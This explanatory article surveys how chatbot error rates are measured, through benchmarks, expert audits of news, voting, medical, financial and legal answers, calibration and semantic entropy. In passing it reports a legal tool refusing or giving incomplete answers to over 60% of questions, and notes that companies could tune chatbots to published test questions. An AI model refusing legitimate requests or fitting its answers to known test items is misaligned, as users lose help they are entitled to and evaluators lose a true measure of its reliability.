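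Other companies' best-known factuality results come from fixed sets of questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists four such tests. The model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of AA-Omniscience correctly. On 100Q-Hard, 60.1% of its responses were correct, 12.9% were uncertain, and the remaining 27% were wrong. The fourth test, ECLeKTic, covers twelve languages and uses facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Google's FACTS Leaderboard also uses fixed questions. Outsiders can check these results more easily than OpenAI's, but the results don't measure how often Claude or Gemini gives users false information.

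### A public test built from logged chats

Researchers can get closer to real use without a company's private data if some users agree to share their conversations. For *WildHallucinations* (2024), Zhao, Goyal and colleagues took 7,919 people, places and other subjects from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between volunteers and chatbots. They asked 15 models to write about each subject and automatically checked the claims in the 118,785 replies against pages from a web search.

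About half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page, and the models consistently made more errors about those. A test like FActScore, which includes only people with Wikipedia pages, therefore leaves out many of the subjects users ask about. Error rates also varied between fields. Giving the models retrieved documents reduced errors only slightly, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current search tools may help more.

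WildHallucinations takes its subjects from real users' conversations but does not use their questions. Someone who mentions a small town to a chatbot may want help with a letter to its council, whereas the test requires a description of the town, which involves many more facts. Each subject also appears only once, however many people asked about it, so obscure subjects count for more than they would in everyday use. Both choices probably push the error rate above what WildChat's volunteers experienced. Those volunteers, who shared their conversations in exchange for free use of a chatbot, may also ask about different things than ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users do.

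## Audits of public chatbots by subject experts

In an audit, journalists, doctors or other specialists put questions to public chatbots and mark the replies against their own knowledge of the subject. They can catch problems that an automatic judge may miss, such as drug advice that leaves out a dangerous interaction. Audits have produced some of the highest published error rates, including 45% for news, 50% for medicine and 57% for personal finance. The markers also counted omissions, poor sourcing and advice that could mislead someone, so these rates aren't the shares of replies that contained a false statement.

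### From a list of questions to an error rate

Auditors may choose common questions, as the British consumer group Which? did when it used search trends to pick 15 questions about money, or they may choose topics on which misinformation is widespread. They put each question to each chatbot and save the reply with its date, since the same product may answer differently a month later. Markers then compare the replies with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain and what counts against it.

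Many rubrics also grade how serious each problem is. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, researchers graded 90 replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about sedation for medical procedures:

| Severity | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 4 | 4.4% |
| Minor overgeneralisation | 84 | 93.3% |
| Moderate unsupported claim | 2 | 2.2% |
| Major, clinically misleading | 0 | 0% |

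The error rate is 96% if problems of every grade count as errors, 2% if only moderate and major ones count, and zero if only major ones do. The researchers explain that the "minor" grade included replies that were generally accurate but simplified or incomplete.

### News

One of the largest international audits of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two of its members, including the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries and 14 languages. According to the toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the study, participants reviewed more than 3,000 replies in June and July 2025.

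The journalists rated each reply on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a slant that the source didn't have) and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of replies. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% and significant accuracy problems 20%. Including minor problems, 81% of replies had at least one problem. In one inaccurate reply, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April.

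The chatbots' results varied widely around the 45% average. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its replies, mostly because of its sourcing, so the other three must have averaged about 35%. The broadcasters also asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own journalism where possible. Few users ask for this, so the sourcing results may not match everyday use.

In its report on the findings, Reuters cited earlier statements by OpenAI and Microsoft that they were working to reduce hallucinations, and by Google that it welcomed feedback on Gemini. Perplexity's website gave an accuracy of 93.9% for its Deep Research mode, but that figure came from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

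The BBC carried out a smaller audit in December 2024. According to Tech.co's *Study* (2025), that audit found problems in 51% of answers and clear factual errors in a fifth. In the 2025 round, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own sample fell to 37%.

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a later audit from Stanford HAI, tested six chatbots on news from six of the BBC's regional services. The chatbots did worse in Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, but nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. The researchers note that those sites may report different figures from the local press, so a chatbot can rely on a reputable source and still give a different answer from the article the question was based on.

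An audit by the company Forum AI shows that a failure rate can be much higher than a factual-error rate. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

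### Civic facts

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) puts the number of models at five. The first report from the project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff wrote a benchmark answer to each question and marked the replies by hand on five criteria:

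- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current.
- Consistency: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: whether the answer is balanced and avoids amplifying misinformation.

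Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. The recurring errors were narrower, with some chatbots giving old figures or policies as current and several describing rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a few cases, a chatbot's answer changed from one day to another.

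The charity's staff got worse answers when they asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models gave misinformation about these images and claims, in some cases even after the charity had published an article on the claim. A chatbot may answer correctly on a well-documented subject such as voter ID and still fail on a week-old rumour, because it has fewer reliable pages to find.

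### Voting information

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger study from Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that the study covered 151,872 answers to common voter questions about 63 closely fought races. The seven systems tested were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

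The results became widely known when NPR, the American public radio network, published McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), in October 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Fewer than half of these, 5.9% of all answers, contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

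Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven systems answered equal numbers of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have lost the chance to vote.

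Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of their work through its API, the interface for developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to questions about elections. Bot Mutiny also quotes OpenAI's objection to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". OpenAI seems to have meant a separate test in which NPR pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates, which did not measure accuracy.

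The interface can matter a great deal for voting questions. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would show information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, when Americans asked about registration and polling places. A test through the API could miss such a feature and so report more errors than voters see. To settle the dispute over Claude, someone would need to put the same questions to both versions on the same days, have the replies marked by people who didn't know which version had produced each one, and publish the replies.

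For AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), election officials and other experts rated the answers of five models. According to Quartz's *AI chatbots are nowhere near ready*, they rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. An answer could receive more than one of these ratings. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that voters in California could vote by text message, which no American state allows. The organisers acknowledged in Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that they had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

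The fall from 51% in 2024 to 13.9% in 2026 doesn't measure how much chatbots improved, because the questions, systems and markers all changed. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, does report improving accuracy, although answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent.

### Medicine

In June 2026, Houston reported in the Irish Times article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of chatbots' answers in a test were "highly problematic". The test covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. These details match an audit by Tiller and colleagues in BMJ Open, *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

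The researchers tested the five chatbots in February 2025. They asked each one ten questions in each of five categories (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for 250 replies in total. Two experts in each category rated the replies. A reply counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. The experts rated 30% of replies somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

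A reply can be problematic without containing a false sentence. The markers paid particular attention to false balance, in which a chatbot presents scientific and unscientific claims as if they had similar support. For example, a reply could mislead a patient by describing an unproven stem-cell clinic alongside an established treatment, even if both descriptions are accurate.

The wording of the questions had a large effect. Closed questions often had a single correct answer, while open-ended ones typically asked for a list. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, states that the open-ended questions produced 40 of the highly problematic replies, about four fifths of them. Chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

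Tiller and colleagues worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic replies are. The audit is useful for finding weaknesses, but the 50% figure isn't an estimate of how often people get bad medical answers. The press release includes no response from the companies.

The release also describes 29 of Grok's 50 replies as highly problematic, but that count probably includes the somewhat problematic replies too. Only about 50 of all 250 replies were graded highly problematic, and the release reports no significant difference in quality between the chatbots.

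Other medical audits separate unsafe answers from those with less serious faults. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 22% to 43% of replies to patients' questions were problematic, depending on the model, but 5% to 13% were unsafe. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers rated the answers of Copilot and Gemini as highly accurate but only moderately complete, and a missing warning can be as dangerous to a patient taking a cancer drug as a false one.

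### Personal finance

The 57% figure for financial questions comes from *Artificial Authority*, a study by the British company Saturn. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on average.

Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs eight such elements and a chatbot gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

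A chatbot asked how much someone can put into an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, might correctly reply "£20,000 a year". The answer still fails if the rubric also requires it to say that the limit covers all of a person's ISAs together and that the tax year ends on 5 April.

Saturn's breakdown of the failures shows how many were omissions. The last column is each share multiplied by the overall failure rate of 57%, assuming Saturn put each failure in only one category.

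| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1% |
| All other failures | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures were incomplete answers. If those contained nothing false, at most about 25% of all answers contained a factual error. The headline that the answers were "wrong" most of the time therefore overstates the results, although an incomplete answer about tax can still cost someone money.

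Models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% on hard ones, which involved several interacting tax rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time. Saturn sells AI to financial advisers, so it benefits if people distrust general chatbots. Randall quotes no reply from the chatbots' makers.

Which? gave partial credit instead. Its researchers marked answers from five free tools on accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility, with up to 20 marks for each. An answer that left out one deadline would lose a few marks out of 100, whereas Saturn would have failed it. Which? found the tools generally good at searching the web and summarising the results.

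Which? also planted errors in some of its questions. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure, which should have been £20,000. Such questions test whether a chatbot will correct its user, which short questions with known answers do not test.

Markers can also judge advice by the likely results of following it. Vereckey writes in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that AI advice encourages people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age, but often fails to adjust properly when they lose a job. Advice that is sound overall could therefore still fail Saturn's test because it left out a tax threshold.

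### Law

The best-known legal figures come from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), for which Matthew Dahl and colleagues at Stanford and Yale asked models specific questions about randomly chosen American federal court cases, such as which judge wrote the opinion. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models had to answer from memory, and randomly chosen cases are usually obscure, so the study resembles a difficult closed-book test more than a typical request for legal help.

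In Stanford's *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested research tools that search legal databases. They wrote roughly 200 questions, some of which contained a false premise. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The hallucination rates were about 17% for Lexis+ AI and for Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product. The rate was 43% for GPT-4 without the databases.

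Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI tied at 17%, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%. Thomson Reuters responded that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used the product. Both results could be right, since the Stanford researchers included questions designed to cause errors.

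In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of legal research that compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers working without AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and suitability, and the lawyers scored 69%.

### Why the rates don't rank the subjects

It would be easy to conclude from these audits that chatbots are worst at finance, slightly better at medicine and best at voting rules. But the auditors chose their questions differently and counted different things:

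| Audit | Questions | What counted against a reply | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (EBU) | Current news | A significant problem of any kind, including sourcing | 45% |
| Voting (Bot Mutiny) | Common voter questions | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| Medicine (Tiller and colleagues) | Topics prone to misinformation, with wording meant to strain the chatbot | Possible ineffective treatment or harm | 50% |
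| Finance (Randall) | Money questions of varying difficulty | Any required element missing or wrong | 57% |
| Law (Magesh and colleagues) | Research questions, some with false premises | A wrong answer or an unsupportive citation | 17–33% |

In a hypothetical set of 100 replies on one subject, 60 are accurate and complete, 25 are accurate but incomplete, ten contain a harmless false statement, and five contain a dangerous one. An auditor who requires complete answers would report a failure rate of 40%. One who counts only false statements would report 15%, and one who counts only dangerous ones would report 5%. The differences between these rates are as large as most of the differences between subjects in the table.

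Even small changes in how an error category is worded can affect the measured rate. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were "incomplete or outdated". A month later, the figure for "outdated or inaccurate" answers was 13.9%, less than half as high, but some of the gap may come from counting incomplete answers in the first figure.

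The overall error rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, as it does on the mix of simple and complex documents in Vectara's tests. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) wrote questions for each of ten states: 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones about disputed claims and past controversies. A reader interested in ordinary questions needs a separate error rate for them.

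None of these audits was set up to compare subjects fairly. That would require auditors to sample questions that people really ask in each field, define errors the same way and use equally strict markers.

### Small samples and repeated questions

Expert marking is slow, so many audits are small. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, researchers marked 11 replies from each of four chatbots to questions about a wrist injury. They found inaccurate or misleading statements in four replies from Copilot, four from Gemini, and none from ChatGPT or Perplexity. A chatbot with a true error rate of 20% would still have about a 9% chance of answering all 11 questions without an error (0.8¹¹), so these results don't show that ChatGPT and Perplexity are reliable on the subject.

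The medical audit in BMJ Open had 50 replies per chatbot. At that sample size, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish between chatbots of similar quality.

Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 replies per chatbot but covers no new subjects after the first day. If a chatbot always gets one of those questions wrong, that question adds 4.5 percentage points to its error rate, however many times the auditors repeat it.

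Saturn's study had 605 replies from each model, five to each of 121 questions. If the replies were independent, the margin of error around a pass rate of 43% would be about 4 percentage points. If a model's five answers to each question were always of the same quality, the margin would be about 9 points, the same as for 121 replies. The real margin lies between the two, because repeated answers to one question are usually similar.

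### Agreement between markers

Experts can disagree about whether an answer is misleading or just brief. Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to measure the experts' agreement. Kappa is 1 when the experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Chance agreement can be high. Suppose two markers each call 10% of replies unsafe. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82% of replies, because both would usually say "safe" (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is:

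(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Agreement on 90% of replies is therefore less impressive than it sounds when unsafe replies are rare.

*Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* examined 150 replies about mouth ulcers. The reviewers agreed closely on safety before they discussed their differences (kappa 0.855). They eventually judged 16 replies (11%) potentially unsafe, or 7% if five minor cases are left out. The researchers note that high agreement shows the reviewers were consistent, but not that the rubric measures what it is supposed to. If a rubric requires every reply to mention a rare side effect, two reviewers can agree perfectly that a sensible reply fails.

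Agreement between markers is especially important in international audits. If journalists in one country are stricter than those in another, chatbots will seem less accurate in the first country's language. Having some markers rate translations of the same replies would help separate differences in strictness from differences in accuracy.

### What people would use instead

Most of these audits give no comparable error rate for search engines, helplines or human professionals. Without one, readers can't judge from a figure such as 14% for voting information whether they would be better off avoiding chatbots.

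Some studies have compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that chatbots exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than traditional search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than those results. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a similar finding for what people learn. In the Vals AI test, the lawyers scored lower than every AI product. These comparisons suggest that a chatbot with a substantial error rate can still be as good as the alternative, but they cover only three kinds of question. Someone who would otherwise read their state's official election website also has a much better alternative than someone who would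 click on the first search result.

### Audits of models that have changed

An audit's results may be published after the model it tested has been replaced. Tiller and colleagues tested their chatbots in February 2025, BMJ Open published the results in April 2026, and the Irish Times reported them in June. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several successors, so readers of the article who opened ChatGPT were using a different system from the one tested, and its error rate could be quite different.

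Full Fact plans further assessments over the next year, which could show whether chatbots are improving on the same civic questions. The charity publishes its questions and benchmark answers so that others can check its marking. But companies can also use them to correct their chatbots' answers to just those 22 questions, so a better score would need to be confirmed with questions the companies haven't seen.

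## Average accuracy and the chance that one answer is wrong

Someone who reads that a chatbot is 90% accurate and then asks it about a drug dose wants to know the chance that this particular answer is wrong. That chance is the *per-query error*, *p*(*q*), which is the share of the system's answers that would be wrong if it were asked the question *q* many times. The answers can vary because the software picks each word partly at random and because a web search may return different pages.

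A test's error rate is an estimate of the average of *p*(*q*) over its *N* questions:

error rate = (*p*(*q*₁) + *p*(*q*₂) + … + *p*(*q*ₙ)) ÷ *N*, where *q*ₙ is the last question

If a model's chances of answering three questions wrongly are 0%, 5% and 85%, its average error rate is 30%, which isn't close to its chance of error on any of them.

### Two systems that are both 90% accurate

Imagine two systems that each get 10% of a test wrong. The uniform system has a 10% chance of error on every question. The patchy system is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth. If a tester asks each question once, they get about the same score. If the tester asks each question ten times, the results look very different:

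| | Uniform system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single try | 10% | 10% |
| Questions answered correctly all ten times | 35% (0.9¹⁰) | 90% |
| Questions answered correctly only some of the time | 65% | 0% |
| Questions answered wrongly all ten times | almost 0% | 10% |

The tester can see this because they have the correct answers, but a user can see only whether the ten answers agree. With the uniform system, the user can tell that something is wrong when the answers disagree, and the most common answer is almost always right, since the chance of five or more wrong answers out of ten is about 0.2%. If the patchy system makes the same mistake each time, its ten answers always agree, so the user can't find its errors by repeating the question.

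The patchy system has one advantage over the uniform one. Its errors always fall on the same questions, so users can avoid those questions if someone works out what they have in common.

### What more a user can learn about one question

A chatbot's average error rate on a test is the chance that it answers a question drawn at random from that test wrongly. For someone who asks a different mix of questions, the average will differ. The average also limits how many questions can be very risky. If it is 10%, at most 20% of the questions can have a 50% or higher chance of a wrong answer, because 20% × 50% is already 10%. But the average doesn't show which questions those are.

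Knowing the topic, how obscure the fact is or how confident the model is can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong:

| What the user knows | Answers | Wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the question | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| It concerns a well-known fact | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| It concerns an obscure fact | 200 | 80 | 40% |
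| The fact is obscure and the model's confidence is high | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| The fact is obscure and the model's confidence is low | 100 | 65 | 65% |

These numbers are invented, but Saturn's results on easy and hard money questions differed by about as much.

Each of these estimates is still an average over a group of questions. Of two obscure questions in the same row, a chatbot could always answer one correctly and get the other wrong 80% of the time. Measuring the error rate for a single question requires asking it more than once.

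### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested whether models that can answer an easy question do so every time. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, or 544 in total, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

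The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers picked from those six would all be right. If a model was right five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so its score on that question is 33%. If it was right four times, its score is 7%. They multiplied the scores for the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right.

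The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the 16-answer measure. The third column of the table shows the calculated result for four tries if a model had the same chance of error on every question, as the uniform system does.

| Model | One try | Four tries, if every question were equally risky | Four tries, measured | All 16 answers in a family, measured |
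|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 84% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 69% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 22% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is very close to the patchy system. Repeating a question four times lowers its score by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. Flash-Lite makes a mixture of consistent and occasional errors, since its score falls by 16 points but stays far above 22%. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from questions a model failed all six times, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

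A correct answer to a similar question is also weak evidence that a given answer is right. Each of the 12 best models failed just one of the four questions in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed any. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers.

These percentages don't measure how consistent chatbots are about facts. Mistakes in reading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed in trials. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's 16-answer score by 4.4 points. When four people tried one question from each family, they also made mistakes, answering 91% correctly.

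Full Fact tests consistency by asking chatbots the same factual questions every day. The charity found a handful of clear failures, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Daily repetition can't show whether an answer varied by chance, because a company may have updated its chatbot overnight or a web page may have changed.

Repeating a question also does not reveal mistakes that the chatbot makes every time. If it gave the same outdated figure every day, the charity could detect the error only by comparing the replies with its benchmark answers.

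### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to estimate the risk for a single answer is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. This works only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. For example, a tester might sort 1,000 answers like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
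|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 93% | 2 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 2, or 6 points.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the user judge a single answer. If the uniform and patchy systems both reported 90% confidence in every answer, both would have a calibration error of zero. The 90% figure would be correct for every question the uniform system answered but wrong for every question the patchy system answered, because the patchy system's true chance of being right is always either 100% or 0%.

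The *Brier score* takes account of this. For each answer, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the stated confidence and squares the result. Stating 90% gives 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Both systems would score 0.09 by always stating 90%. The uniform system can't do better than that, but the patchy system could score zero if it stated 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones.

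*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a confidence with each answer. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among the four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite getting only 70.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

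Calibration also depended on the type of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident when asked to recall a particular word from a well-known book, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Models can still be very confident when they are wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies gave 167 wrong answers, and stated a confidence above 80% for 120 of them (72%). This is the share of wrong answers that were confident, not the chance that a confident answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and is highly confident in 850 of the right ones and 72 of the wrong ones. A highly confident answer then has an 8% chance of being wrong (72 ÷ 922), compared with 36% for the others (28 ÷ 78). The stated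 confidence is useful here, even though the model is highly confident in most of its wrong answers.

Developers could use well-calibrated confidence scores to decide when a model should decline to answer. Marking rules that penalise guessing are also meant to encourage models to decline when their confidence is low. The scores may be less useful to the public. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric instead of real uncertainty, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average.

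### How a calibrated average can hide a badly calibrated subject

Overconfidence on one subject can cancel out underconfidence on another. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of American states and overconfident about academic citations. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Subject | Answers | Stated confidence | Right |
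|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 500 | 80% | 98% |
| Academic citations | 500 | 80% | 62% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration, but a researcher who asks only for citations will get a wrong one 38% of the time, nearly twice as often as the model's stated confidence implies.

Checking calibration separately for each subject helps, but the same problem can occur within a subject. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied software that predicts whether a model's answer is right. They had already corrected its predictions topic by topic. For computer-security answers with a predicted chance of 70–80%, the results were:

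| Answers | Average predicted chance | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| The model's written reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| The rest | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These figures imply that about two fifths of the answers were in the group with 50% accuracy. The predictor barely distinguished them from the other answers.

The remedy, *multicalibration*, requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. In its basic form, the software finds the group and confidence level where a correction would help most, and replaces the prediction with the share of answers in that group that were right. It repeats this until the remaining errors are small. Adding groups based on the model's reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions, compared with correcting for topic alone. Fedorova and colleagues ran these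 tests on one small open model, Qwen3-8B, so the gain may differ for the models behind popular chatbots.

### Comparing several answers to the same question

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask the question several times and see how much the answers vary. Simply comparing the words would exaggerate the variation, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures variation in meaning instead. The version that needs only the text of the answers works as follows:

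1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another model makes this comparison.
3. Calculate the share of the answers in each group.
4. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign.

If seven answers have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, the semantic entropy is:

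−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| Seven, two and one | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

In one of the researchers' examples, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A user who saw a high entropy would know not to rely on either answer.

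The grouping step can also cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these compatible answers in different groups, so the entropy was high.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the exact wording. These figures come from older models, Llama 2 and others of its generation.

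Software can apply the same idea to a longer answer, one fact at a time. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), by Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, describes software that picks out the key facts in a reply, writes a question about each and asks the model those questions. One reply gave the years of Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When the software asked for the years separately, the model answered 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the software flagged that part of the reply. On two small open models, this method ranked first or second among those tested on every dataset.

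### Mistakes that repetition doesn't reveal

Agreement among repeated answers can lower the estimated risk only so far, because some wrong answers are the same every time. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It always answers 850 correctly, always repeats the same wrong answer for each of another 50, and has an even chance of answering each of the other 100 correctly or incorrectly. On a single try, its error rate is 10%. If a user asks each question ten times and accepts only unanimous answers, almost all of the 100 uncertain questions are excluded. About 900 remain, and 50 of those answers are wrong, or 5.6%. Asking a hundred times instead of ten wouldn't reduce this rate further.

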